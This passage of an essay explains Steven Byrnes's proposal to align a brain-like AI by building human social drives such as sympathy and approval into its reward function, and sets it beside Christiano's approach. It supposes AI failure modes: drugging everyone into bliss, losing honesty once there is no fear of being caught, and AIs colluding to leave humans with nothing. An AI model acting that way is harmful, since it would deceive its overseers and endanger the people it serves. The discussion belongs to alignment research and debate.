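Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is working on an approach that needs neither an emulation nor a complete account of motivation. In a 2026 essay, he supposes that engineers have discovered how the human cortex learns and are about to build an AI that learns the same way. They have to write its reward function, the part of the program that makes some things feel good or bad to it, as eating does to a hungry person. Byrnes suggests starting from the innate drives that make people care about one another. He argues that if humans can bring about a good future, an AI with sufficiently similar motives probably can too.

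He concentrates on two drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes other people's pleasure feel good and their suffering feel bad. He thinks this drive alone would produce an AI that strapped everyone to tables and kept them blissful on heroin. "Approval Reward" makes it feel good to be someone others would admire. He thinks it leads humans to take pride in being honest, respect other people's wishes and habitually follow social norms, all of which would discourage drugging people. He would leave other human drives, such as bloodlust, out of the AI.

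Engineers would need to understand only a few of the brain's circuits to try this, and Byrnes has published a sketch of how those circuits might work. But they would also have to predict what the drives would do in an AI with no human body or childhood and far more power than any person. He worries that the AI might care about teddy bears, or fail to care about humans. He also considers both sides of whether honesty depends on the fear of getting caught, which a very powerful AI wouldn't have. He concludes that some decent motives could survive without that fear, but only in the right setup. A complete account of motivation would help greatly with such questions, though the plan doesn't require one.

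In an earlier discussion, Byrnes suggested that people might approve of the process without knowing where it would lead, as they do when they leave the world to their children. A critic replied that each generation has so far been able to correct the previous one's mistakes, but that a powerful AI could make mistakes permanent. The critic added that humans and AIs might both become selfish after long reflection, and that the AIs might then cooperate with one another and leave humans with nothing. Byrnes accepts that the danger is serious and presents his idea as possibly the least bad option. He thinks the scenario he describes would probably end in human extinction.

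Byrnes and Christiano leave much of the thinking to a mind that doesn't yet exist. Christiano's would be a copy of someone such as Ruth, who could at least regard its conclusions as her own. Byrnes's would be a new kind of creature with human drives that Byrnes selected. He chose sympathy over bloodlust because he already thought sympathy was better, not because of anything in neuroscience.
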